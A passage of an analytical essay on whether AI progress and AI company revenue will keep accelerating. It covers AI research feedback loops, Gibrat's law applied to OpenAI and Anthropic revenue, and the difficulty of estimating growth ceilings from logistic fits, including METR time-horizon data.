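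Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9% per ECI point. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, the ECI score of Anthropic's models rose by 16 points. Early in that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster, and one found that it slowed them down. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

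The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported their own gains as 1.4x to 2x. Other inputs are just as uncertain. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Needed per ECI point | Estimated per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 15% | 9% |
| AI makes staff 2x as productive, not 4x | 15% | 4% |
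| Staff account for only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| The whole 4x gain came with the latest 8 points | 15% | 17% |
| Algorithms improve 10x a year, not 3x | 7% | 9% |

The third row assumes that researchers' salaries make up an estimated third or so of the cost of developing models. Making staff four times as productive would then raise total research effort only 1.6-fold. The fourth row matters because 9% is an average over more than a year, while the condition depends on the value of the next point. If AI was of little use to researchers until recently, the average is too low.

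The calculation is good evidence that the loop was weak on average over 2025 and early 2026. It is much weaker evidence about late 2026, because either of the last two rows would reverse the conclusion. It also leaves out the loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. At 9% per point, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, then 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. The loop could therefore eventually make algorithmic progress driven by more staff and chips 2.4 times as fast. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 fits such a loop, but it doesn't show that the acceleration would continue if the company stopped adding staff and chips.

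Most of the evidence for a stronger loop comes from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic reports that each engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Claude models from 2025 made better decisions about AI research than human researchers half the time, and that Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in the share of its research compute spent on coding models, which suggests that the company finds them much more useful than before.

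None of these figures measures how much AI speeds up research. Lines of code are an input to research, and extra code may be worth less than the code people would have written anyway. OpenAI's figure shows fast growth but not the current size of the share, which could have started near zero. Naam's comparison of METR's chart with OpenAI's research tasks points the other way, but it also relies on a company's own data.

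Tests of AI research ability give mixed results too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the companies' published safety reports show that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, such as making a piece of code run faster. The same models still fail most complex debugging tasks.

AI's uneven abilities could make an acceleration temporary. Suppose training a model has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the compute needed for that part, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates while the easy part improves, then stalls until AI can improve the other part. Someone who measured the loop during the spurt would find it above the threshold and might extrapolate hyperbolic growth.

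Forecasters disagree widely about the odds of a large acceleration. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast may be compatible with the lower odds in the METR study, because an AI could build its successor without help and growth could still fail to triple if each new improvement took longer to find than the last.

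Cunningham and colleagues think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate than broad ones, at least in the near term. An acceleration limited to work that a computer can check would show up in ECI and METR's time horizon, but it might add much less to the range of work customers pay for.

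## Whether growth slows as AI companies and their market get larger

In *Les inégalités économiques* (1931), the French engineer Robert Gibrat suggested that a company's size makes no difference to its relative growth. Economists have tested this idea for decades with company data, which can separate the effect of size on growth from the effect of date.

### Gibrat's law

Under Gibrat's law, a company's expected relative growth and the spread of possible outcomes are the same at every size. Each year, chance multiplies the company's size by a factor from the same distribution for all companies:

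Xₜ = Xₜ₋₁·(1 + εₜ)

Here εₜ is the company's relative growth in year t. Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into a sum:

ln Xₜ = ln X₀ + ln(1 + ε₁) + ln(1 + ε₂) + … + ln(1 + εₜ)

If the yearly terms are independent, the central limit theorem makes their sum over t years roughly normal when t is large, with mean μt and variance σ²t, where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of a single term. The logarithm of size is then roughly normal too, so size is roughly lognormal. Most companies are small, and a few are very large. Gibrat found this pattern in French manufacturing. Luck alone can produce it, even if the largest companies are no better run than the rest.

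The standard test is a regression of growth on the logarithm of starting size:

ln Xₜ₊₁ − ln Xₜ = a + b·ln Xₜ + error

Gibrat's law implies that b, the slope of growth rate against log size, is zero. A negative b means that smaller companies grow faster. For companies that follow dX/dt = kX^r, b is roughly (r − 1) times the relative growth rate. If they grow about 5% a year and r is 0.9, a tenfold difference in size changes growth by only about one percentage point, and detecting that effect takes a large sample.

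Leaving out companies that fail can bias this test. Suppose every company, large or small, has an even chance of growing or shrinking by 20% in a year. Large companies that shrink stay in business, but small companies that shrink close. Among the survivors, small companies grew 20% and large ones didn't grow on average. A regression on the survivors then gives a negative b, although size didn't affect a company's chance of growing.

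*Entry, Gibrat's Law, Innovation, and the Growth of Firms* (Mansfield, 1962) showed that whether Gibrat's law holds depends on which companies the test includes. In American industries such as steel and petroleum refining, small companies were more likely to close, and those that survived tended to grow faster and more erratically than large companies. *The Relationship Between Firm Size and Firm Growth in the US Manufacturing Sector* (Hall, 1987) weakly rejected the law for smaller companies listed on the stock market and accepted it for larger ones. *The Relationship Between Firm Growth, Size, and Age* (Evans, 1987) found that growth fell with both size and age in most of 100 manufacturing industries. Hall and Evans both allowed for closures and concluded that closures didn't explain the faster growth of small companies.

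The evidence against the second half of Gibrat's law, the constant spread, is stronger. Stanley, Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues (1996), in *Scaling behaviour in the growth of companies*, found that the spread of growth rates among American manufacturers falls as about the −0.15 power of sales. A company with a hundred times the sales therefore has about half the spread. They also found that very high and very low growth rates are more common than a normal distribution would predict. In their distribution, the chance that a company's logarithmic growth beats the average by x is

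½·e^(−√2·x/σ)

Suppose two companies both have expected growth of zero, but σ is 0.3 for the one with $1 billion in sales and 0.15 for the one with $100 billion. The smaller company has about a 1 in 50 chance of doubling its sales in a year, and the larger has about a 1 in 1,400 chance. A lack of very large companies that doubled their sales is therefore weak evidence that expected growth falls with size.

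### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

You and Bye added the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic together, because much of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with OpenAI.

| Period | Combined run rate | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1x |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7x |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion | 7.5x |

Growth sped up while revenue rose fiftyfold, but has since slowed. The three average growth rates, plotted against size, give a growth exponent of about 1.2. A hyperbola with that exponent would reach infinity around September 2028, but three averages are far too little data for such a forecast.

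Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gupta summarises in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*. Together that makes about $131 billion. You and Bye also mention a combined figure of about $55 billion for the end of March, which makes it possible to split up 2026:

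| Period in 2026 | Combined run rate | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $30 billion to $55 billion | 11x |
| April to July | $55 billion to $105 billion | 7x |
| August to October | $105 billion to $131 billion | 2.4x |

The dates and amounts behind these rates are rough, and You and Bye warn against taking such calculations literally. OpenAI's figure is the most doubtful. At the end of September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Using $70 billion instead of $50 billion, growth in the last period would be 4.3x a year, which is still a marked slowdown. The $50 billion figure fits better with OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, an average pace of $40 billion a year.

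Quarterly revenue lags behind the run rate, so it shows less of the slowdown. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, so its quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47%. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The two companies' combined growth in the third quarter is equivalent to nearly 5x a year, similar to 2025. Whether growth has really fallen to half that rate depends on the run rates since August.

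Anthropic's run rate is a noisy measure of growth over such short periods. Ehsan explains that the company calculates it by multiplying usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adding 12 times monthly subscription fees, so one good month can raise it a lot. The run rate rose only about 9% in August and September combined, then 14% in October alone.

### How much the accounting matters

The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the provider's fee as a cost, while OpenAI records only what the provider passes on to it.

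These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, and fees to cloud providers and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Subtracting fees of about that size from revenue of $16.3 billion lowers it by about a sixth. The same proportional cut would reduce the $81 billion run rate to about $67 billion, still well above OpenAI's.

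Counting partners' fees as revenue affects Anthropic's growth rate less than its level of revenue. Its first-half revenue was 14 times that of a year earlier, and without the fees it would have been 12 or 13 times. The accounting difference matters for ranking the two companies, but it can't have caused the acceleration.

### Acceleration from two steady growth rates

A total can accelerate even if none of its parts does. Suppose one company starts at size 1 and grows 3.4x a year, while another starts at 0.1 and grows 10x a year.

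| Year | First company | Second company | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | |
| 1 | 3.4 | 1 | 4.4 | 4.0x |
| 2 | 11.6 | 10 | 21.6 | 4.9x |
| 3 | 39.3 | 100 | 139.3 | 6.5x |

Both companies grow exponentially, but the total looks hyperbolic. The total's relative growth rate G is an average of the companies' rates gᵢ, weighted by their shares sᵢ of revenue. A company that grows faster than average gains share, at the rate sᵢ(gᵢ − G). If each company's own rate stays constant, the average changes at

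dG/dt = Σ sᵢ(gᵢ − G)²

The right-hand side is the variance of the growth rates. It can't be negative, so the total accelerates whenever companies grow at different constant rates. The acceleration fades as the fastest company comes to dominate the total.

Anthropic's growing share of its combined revenue with OpenAI accounts for a little over a third of the rise in their combined relative growth rate since 2024. At the start of that year, OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $2 billion and Anthropic's about $0.1 billion. If they had grown at constant rates of 3.4x and 10x a year, combined growth would have been 3.7x in 2024, 4.2x in 2025 and 5.1x a year in the first seven and a half months of 2026. The actual figures were 3.1x, 4.7x and 7.5x.

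Most of the rest came from Anthropic, which grew from $9 billion to $65 billion between January and the end of July, a pace of about 30x a year. A change in product mix may also have contributed to that pace, because a new product that grows faster than the rest of a company raises the company's growth rate as the product's share of sales increases. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, reached a run rate of $1 billion within six months of its launch in 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

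OpenAI's growth shows no such acceleration. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) estimates growth of 13.8x a year from March through December 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, and 3.2x a year from then until August 2025. Growth stayed nearly constant after 2023 while the run rate rose from $2 billion to more than $40 billion in August 2026. With r = 0.9, growth of 3.2x at $2 billion would have slowed to about 2.4x at $40 billion, yet the run rate tripled in the last year of that period. The stall since September is the first clear departure from the trend.

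Anthropic was the smaller company at the start of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and each time it then grew faster. Forecasters pay attention to Anthropic because it grew, so its apparent fit with the usual finding that small companies grow faster has the same selection problem as the early tests of Gibrat's law. Other dedicated AI developers, such as Mistral and the Chinese laboratories, still had run rates below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026, according to You and Bye. Including them would weaken any link between small size and fast growth.

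### When Anthropic overtook OpenAI

Early in 2026, Epoch AI used separate exponentials for the two companies to forecast when Anthropic would overtake OpenAI. It fitted each company's run rate from the time it first reached $1 billion, which gave growth of 3.4x a year for OpenAI (90% interval 3.3x to 3.6x) and 10x for Anthropic (8x to 12x). If OpenAI's run rate is O and Anthropic's is A, the exponentials cross after

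ln(O/A) / (g_A − g_O) years

where g_A and g_O are the relative growth rates. Epoch AI's estimate for the crossing was August 2026, at a run rate of about $43 billion, with an interval from February 2026 to April 2027.

Epoch AI also found weak evidence that Anthropic's revenue growth was already slowing. A model in which growth slowed to 7x a year in July 2025 had a moderately better BIC score than the simple exponential, and it moved the projected date when Anthropic's revenue would overtake OpenAI's to December. Both companies expected slower growth than these fits projected. OpenAI reportedly budgeted for 2.2x in 2026 and Anthropic for 4x or less, which implied that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI sometime in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been more confident in December 2025, when he said that overtaking OpenAI within a year was perhaps the most likely outcome,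 according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic's revenue run rate passed OpenAI's in about April or May. Anthropic's was $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May, while OpenAI's was about $30 billion at the end of April, interpolating between January and August. Anthropic would still have been ahead in May if a sixth of its run rate were deducted for partners' fees. In August, Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic led by the latest published run rates.

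The simple forecast was three or four months too late, but the actual date fell well within its interval. It was more accurate than the curve with a bend, even though that curve had the better BIC. After the apparent slowdown, Anthropic grew faster than it ever had, and by May it had passed the $36 billion it would have reached at the end of the year with 4x growth.

The forecast is still little evidence that revenue grows exponentially. Up to July, Anthropic grew about three times as much per year as the fit assumed, and OpenAI grew somewhat less than assumed. The forecast date was nearly right because the gap between the two companies was closing so fast that even large errors moved the date by only a few months. At the fit's rate of 10x a year from $9 billion, Anthropic's run rate would have been about $34 billion at the end of July, roughly half the actual figure.

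### Earlier fast-growing companies

In 2025, OpenAI projected that its revenue would rise from $13 billion that year to about $100 billion in 2028, growing 2.3x, 2x and then 1.6x. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* looked for American companies that had grown similarly in the past fifty years without relying on mergers.

Four companies had grown from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in annual revenue in three years: Google, Uber, the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy. Only Google went on to reach $100 billion. Seven companies had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion within ten years. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, and median growth in the group was 1.3x a year. Outside the United States, TikTok's owner ByteDance took five years.

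Doubling revenue in a single year from above $10 billion was also rare. Nvidia did it twice, and Gilead Sciences and Cheniere once each. Gilead had a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere benefited from a jump in gas prices. Both companies' revenues levelled off and fell over the next two years.

This record is a reason to expect slower growth, but the comparison has limits. Epoch AI found many of the examples by asking AI models and checking some of the answers, so it may have missed others. The 1.3x a year figure covers only the seven companies that reached $100 billion, so it is too high for a typical company with $10 billion in sales. Growth rates also vary less among larger companies, so few of them would be likely to double even if Gibrat's law held for average growth.

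Anthropic is already an exception to the pattern. Its revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, nearly eleven times the 2025 figure. None of Epoch AI's examples grew that much in one year from a similar base.

OpenAI also seems likely to beat the projection it made in 2025 for its 2026 revenue, which works out at $30 billion. Its revenue was about $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third, and at an annual run rate of $50 billion it would be another $12.5 billion in the fourth. Those three quarters add up to about $29 billion, before counting the first.

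OpenAI has nevertheless missed a newer, higher target. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* reports that the run rate at the end of November was almost 20% below OpenAI's internal goal for the quarter, which implies a goal of about $62 billion. Growing from $50 billion to $62 billion in a quarter equals 2.4x a year, so even meeting the goal would have meant slower growth than the 3.2x of earlier years.

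Anthropic also expects its revenue growth to slow. Its revenue target for 2028 is $190 billion to $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. Reaching that from $50 billion in 2026 would require revenue to about double each year. Anthropic's targets have so far been too low to predict its growth well, and the company now has a legal reason to be cautious in what it tells investors.

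### A fixed market or a growing one

AI revenue can grow because more customers buy what AI can already do, or because AI becomes able to do more. Let M be the value of the sales that today's AI would eventually make if it stopped improving, and s the share of those sales that it already makes. Revenue is M·s, so the relative growth rates add up:

g_revenue = g_M + g_s

Diffusion, the spread of an existing product through its market, raises s. If M is fixed, s follows an S-shaped curve such as the logistic, and revenue growth slows as fewer potential customers remain. New capabilities raise M, which has no such limit.

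Suppose M doubles every year while s rises from 5% to 15% and then to 45%. Revenue grows sixfold each year. But s can't triple again, and once it levels off, revenue can only double each year. A forecaster who extrapolates sixfold growth would overestimate revenue even though capability keeps improving at the same pace.

Anthropic's customer numbers are consistent with fast diffusion. The number of customers that pay it $100,000 or more a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026, or 12.5-fold, while quarterly revenue rose 12.3-fold, so revenue per large customer barely changed. Two more years at that pace would give it nearly 1.9 million such customers, so this growth has to slow soon. However, a customer that increases its spending from $50,000 to $150,000 also counts as a new large customer, so the figures don't distinguish wider adoption from heavier use by existing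 customers. About 250 customers pay $10 million or more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

ChatGPT is closer to the limits of its market, at least in number of users. It has about 100 million paying customers, 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, and ten times as many would exceed the world's population. OpenAI can still persuade more of them to pay, or earn money from the rest through advertising, which is a small but fast-growing part of its revenue. Advertising sales reached an annualised $3 billion on the Monday after Thanksgiving, a peak shopping day, up from $2 billion less than a month earlier, according to Gupta.

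The argument that the market is growing is based on jumps in revenue after particular advances in capability. You and Bye point to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which took OpenAI from at most tens of millions of dollars a year to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, and to Claude Opus 4.5, whose release in late 2025 preceded the boom in AI programming agents. If every such advance opens its own market, total revenue is a sum of S-curves and can keep growing as long as the advances continue.

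More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This shows that customers switch to new models quickly, but most of them might have kept paying for the old ones if no new ones had been released. Measuring how much revenue the new models added would require knowing what revenue would have been without them, which nobody can observe.

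A new model can score higher on benchmarks without opening a new market or bringing a jump in revenue. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, and its run rate at the end of the month was no higher than in September. However, two weeks is a short time to judge a product, and OpenAI had undercharged most subscribers for using the model because of a billing error.

Epoch AI's 2025 essay on OpenAI's projections gives a rough estimate of M. It assumes that OpenAI's products could make people 10% more productive in work they can do remotely, that such work accounts for 20% of a $110 trillion world economy, and that OpenAI captures 10% of the gain. The result is $220 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales are already about 60% of that figure, so if it were a fixed ceiling, their growth should be slowing sharply by now. But an estimate of M based on today's products can become outdated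 within a year, and doubling both the productivity gain and the share that AI companies capture raises this one to $880 billion.

### Competition, prices and the supply of compute

The slowdown since August does not show that the market is filling up, because there are several other possible explanations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes Anthropic's weak third quarter mainly to its products, saying that customers disliked several of its models and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He expected growth to pick up after the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and the 14% rise in October fits that. But the two companies' combined total also slowed, and customers moving from one to the other would change that total only through differences in price and accounting.

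Falling prices could explain part of that. OpenAI cut some prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. The price of AI text processing has fallen 97% since the end of 2024, according to data from the investment research firm Morningstar reported by Yeni Şafak. If usage grows 10x a year, revenue grows 3.3x when prices fall by two thirds but only 2x when they fall by 80%. Revenue growth can therefore slow even if growth in usage and capability does not.

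Price cuts may also reflect lasting competition. Freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Yeni Şafak cites. On the developer platform Vercel, their share of text traffic rose from 13% in April to more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of spending there, so customers were willing to pay more for better models on at least some tasks.

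Sales also depend on how much computing power a company has. Anthropic says demand for its models has consistently exceeded the compute available, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, 3.8 times as much as a year earlier. Revenue per dollar of that spending rose 3.7-fold, from $0.50 to $1.82. Multiplying the two increases gives the 14-fold rise in revenue.

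Only compute spending can keep growing for long at anything like its recent pace. Revenue per dollar of compute rose because Anthropic used its chips more profitably, and at most 27% of its compute spending goes to serving paying customers. Spending all of it on serving them would raise revenue less than fourfold and leave nothing for research. If revenue per dollar of compute stopped rising, Anthropic's revenue could grow only as fast as its compute spending, which recently grew about 4x a year. Any limits on capital and construction that slowed compute growth would then slow revenue growth too.

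### Six years to the size of the world economy

If AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years, according to You and Bye. World output last year was $118 trillion, a World Bank figure that Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* quotes. That is about 1,100 times the combined run rate of $105 billion, so the time needed is

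ln 1,124 / ln 3 = 6.4 years

Starting from You and Bye's figure of nearly $200 billion for the whole generative AI market shortens this to 5.8 years.

You and Bye call the extrapolation "very" naive and use it to argue that either growth slows within six years or AI transforms the economy. The arithmetic is sound, but a mild slowdown would extend the timeline by years. With r = 0.9 and the same initial growth of 3x a year, the same increase in revenue takes 9.3 years instead of 6.4. If annual growth falls from 3x to 2x, 1.5x and then 1.25x, as they describe for maturing companies, then after four years the two companies would be earning about $1.2 trillion a year, compared with $8.5 trillion if revenue tripled every year.

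Revenue also differs from output, or GDP, which counts only value added. A company's value added is what it sells minus what it buys from other companies. Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 but spent about $9 billion of it on compute and paid nearly $3 billion to sales partners, so less than a third could be value added by Anthropic itself. Most of the rest was value added by cloud providers, chip makers and their suppliers.

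The same money can appear in several companies' revenue. If a software company pays $1 million for Claude and sells its program to consumers for $10 million, the two companies' revenues add up to $11 million, but output is $10 million. This is why the combined revenue of all the world's companies is much larger than world output. AI revenue could therefore in principle reach $118 trillion while AI companies and their suppliers accounted for only part of the economy.

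AI revenue can grow without adding to total output. If an advertiser moves $1 million from Google to ChatGPT, AI revenue rises by $1 million and total output may stay the same. On the other hand, AI can be worth more to customers than they pay for it. Epoch AI's essay mentions an estimate that this extra value to consumers is about ten times AI revenue, and GDP leaves most of it out.

A nearer threshold is more informative than the six-year one. You and Bye calculate that, on the current trend, the leading AI companies' revenue will match the annual increase in world output in less than four years. After that, AI revenue could keep tripling only by replacing a large amount of other spending or by making the economy grow much faster. Either would be visible in economic statistics well before AI revenue approached world output.

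## Whether early data can reveal a ceiling

AI revenue can't keep tripling for long once it is as large as the world economy, and limits on money, power and construction will probably slow the growth of compute before then. If growth is logistic, the data contain very little information about where it will level off until the quantity is close to half its ceiling.

### How little a distant ceiling changes growth

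The relative growth rate of a logistic curve, k(1 − X/K), is lower than its initial value by only the fraction X/K. A quantity that initially tripled every year still grows at 2.97x a year when it reaches a hundredth of its ceiling, and at 2.7x a year when it reaches a tenth.

Its size falls behind just as slowly. If E is the size it would have reached with no ceiling, and it started far below K, then

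X ≈ E / (1 + E/K), which means X/E ≈ 1 − X/K

By the time the quantity reaches a tenth of the ceiling, it may have grown a hundredfold, yet it is therefore only 10% smaller than if it had kept tripling. An exponential fitted to that whole rise would have a slightly lower growth rate, which would hide most of the gap. With evenly spaced data, the fitted curve would overshoot the last value by about 4%.

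The shortfall reaches a factor of two only at the midpoint. Errors of that size are common in AI data. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the confidence interval for a single model's time horizon often extends a factor of two in both directions. Averaging over many models helps, but the ceiling has to be estimated from a small bend at the end of the series, where there are few models.

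Rearranging the logistic equation gives the ceiling in terms of the current relative growth rate g:

K = X / (1 − g/k)

When X is small, g/k is close to 1, so K depends on the tiny difference between them. The table shows how far off the estimate of K is if g is 10% too low or too high. Ceilings are in multiples of the current size.

| Current size, as a share of K | Growth per year (3x at first) | True ceiling | Estimate if g is 10% too low | Estimate if g is 10% too high |
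|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97x | 100 | 9 | no ceiling |
| 10% | 2.7x | 10 | 5.3 | 100 |
| 25% | 2.3x | 4 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 1.7x | 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Real estimates of AI growth are less certain than this. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 extends about 20% either side of the estimate, and a forecaster also has to estimate k.

### Simulated curves and real epidemics

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured the errors in S-curve fits by fitting about 35,000 curves to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence.

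The rule is hard to apply to a quantity that is still growing, because knowing that the data cover half the curve requires knowing the ceiling, and fitted curves estimate the ceiling unreliably. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) warns that logistic fits are biased towards low ceilings and that noise worsens the bias. He usually makes several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

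The forecaster also has to choose whether to fit the curve to revenue per period or to cumulative revenue. Modis fitted a logistic curve to each for Microsoft, using quarterly revenue for the first, and got very different forecasts. The quarterly fit assumes the company is permanent, while the cumulative fit assumes it is a passing phenomenon, like a single product. Anyone who fits an S-curve to OpenAI's revenue has to make the same choice, and the revenue figures can't show which assumption is right.

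Epidemics are a good test because their growth has a known cause and always ends. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) uses a model in which uninfected people can enter and leave confinement. If confinement is strong enough, cases peak and fall. If it is too weak, cases keep growing exponentially at a lower rate until few people are left to infect. The curve bends in both cases, so a bend doesn't show that a peak is coming.

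When fitted to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, the model matched past cases well, but its 95% range for future cases included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. It gave a 26% chance that confinement would make cases peak. Cases did peak around 18 April, though Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March.

Better data would not have solved the problem. Castro and colleagues also generated error-free data from the model, using settings under which confinement fails. By their formula, cases in this simulated epidemic double every 1.7 days at first and eventually every 31 days. A fit to the growth phase still gave a wide range of possible futures and a 3% chance that confinement would succeed.

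A logistic or Gompertz curve can't represent growth that slows without stopping, so fitting one to any lasting slowdown produces a ceiling. Growth in training compute for the largest AI models seems to have slowed in 2018 but continued at several-fold a year. Someone who fitted a logistic curve soon afterwards could have mistaken that slowdown for the approach to a ceiling.

Studies of other outbreaks found similar timing. In *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, the estimated final size converged only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* found that the turning points of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, including the start of a second wave, became detectable five to ten days after they happened. With data up to 25 May, the day after the last turning point, the estimated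 final number of cases was 223, with an interval of 200 to 247. By early June the estimate had settled at about 249, just outside that interval.

The Zika study also improved its forecast by fixing the turning point at a plausible date. Mosquito numbers in Brazil drop sharply from May, so the turning point probably had to come before then. The equivalent for AI is to estimate a ceiling from physical limits on compute instead of from the shape of the curve.

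### A sigmoid through METR's time horizons

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's time horizons had already passed the midpoint of an S-curve. They fitted a sigmoid, or logistic curve, to the horizons and release dates of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where absolute growth peaks, was 6 June 2025.

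METR had also fitted a sigmoid to data up to March 2025 and found an inflection point far in the future. The simulations and epidemics suggest that fits will disagree this much when most of the curve is still missing. METR gives this instability as one reason for not using a logistic trend.

The two fits also used different measures of error. METR fitted its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, but Ge and colleagues minimised squared error in minutes. With squared error, predicting 120 minutes when the actual horizon is 140 adds 400 to the total, while predicting 2 when it is 4 adds only 4. The sigmoid therefore depends mostly on the few models with the longest horizons. Castro and colleagues fitted their epidemic data on a log scale to avoid giving later dates too much weight.

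METR's errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, so a log scale suits them better than a scale in minutes. Measuring error in minutes would make sense if every horizon were uncertain by the same number of minutes.

The sigmoid's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair to the exponential, which METR hadn't fitted to minimise errors in minutes. They also say the data can't rule out either curve.

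Their second model offers a reason for growth to level off. It treats the horizon as a product of two abilities:

h = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r)

Here b is the ability of the base model, r is the ability that reasoning training adds, and each follows its own sigmoid over time. For models without reasoning, r is zero. In the fit, the midpoint is November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base ability had begun to level off when reasoning training arrived, and reasoning kept the total growing. Once reasoning levels off too, growth ends unless someone finds a third source of improvement.

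The relative growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' rates, so one factor can keep the product growing after another has stopped. Ge and colleagues prove that for a simpler product of evenly spaced sigmoids, this rate falls in steps as each factor passes its midpoint. With three factors, it starts at three times the rate of a single factor, then falls to about two, one and zero times that rate. They call this exponential growth with a decaying base, meaning it is slower than exponential. This pattern can't by itself explain why METR's horizons sped up in 2024. The fitted model can, because in it reasoning adds nothing until the first reasoning model appears.

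The evidence for the two-part model is weak. Its squared error was 204, compared with 2,875 for a version in which both abilities grow exponentially. But that version includes METR's single exponential as a special case, with γ₂ close to zero, and METR's curve had an error of only 340, so the exponential version could have fit about as well. It scored worse because Ge and colleagues fitted these models to success rates on tasks and then compared their errors in minutes. The large gap is therefore little evidence of whether the two abilities level off.

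Their more persuasive argument is that if growth has depended on a series of breakthroughs, extending the exponential trend means predicting that breakthroughs will keep arriving at a similar pace. Modis defends logistic forecasts in almost the same way. When marketers objected that a competitor might launch a powerful new product, he replied that competitors had often done so before, so the curve already allowed for it. Both extrapolations assume the future will bring the same kinds of events as the past, yet they give opposite forecasts.

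Ge and colleagues say they aim to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible. *Position*, a version of their paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, states the same aim but has a much firmer subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

### The models that came afterwards

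A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Two months after the inflection date, GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes on METR's original tasks, so the simple sigmoid implies a ceiling of at most about four and a half hours.

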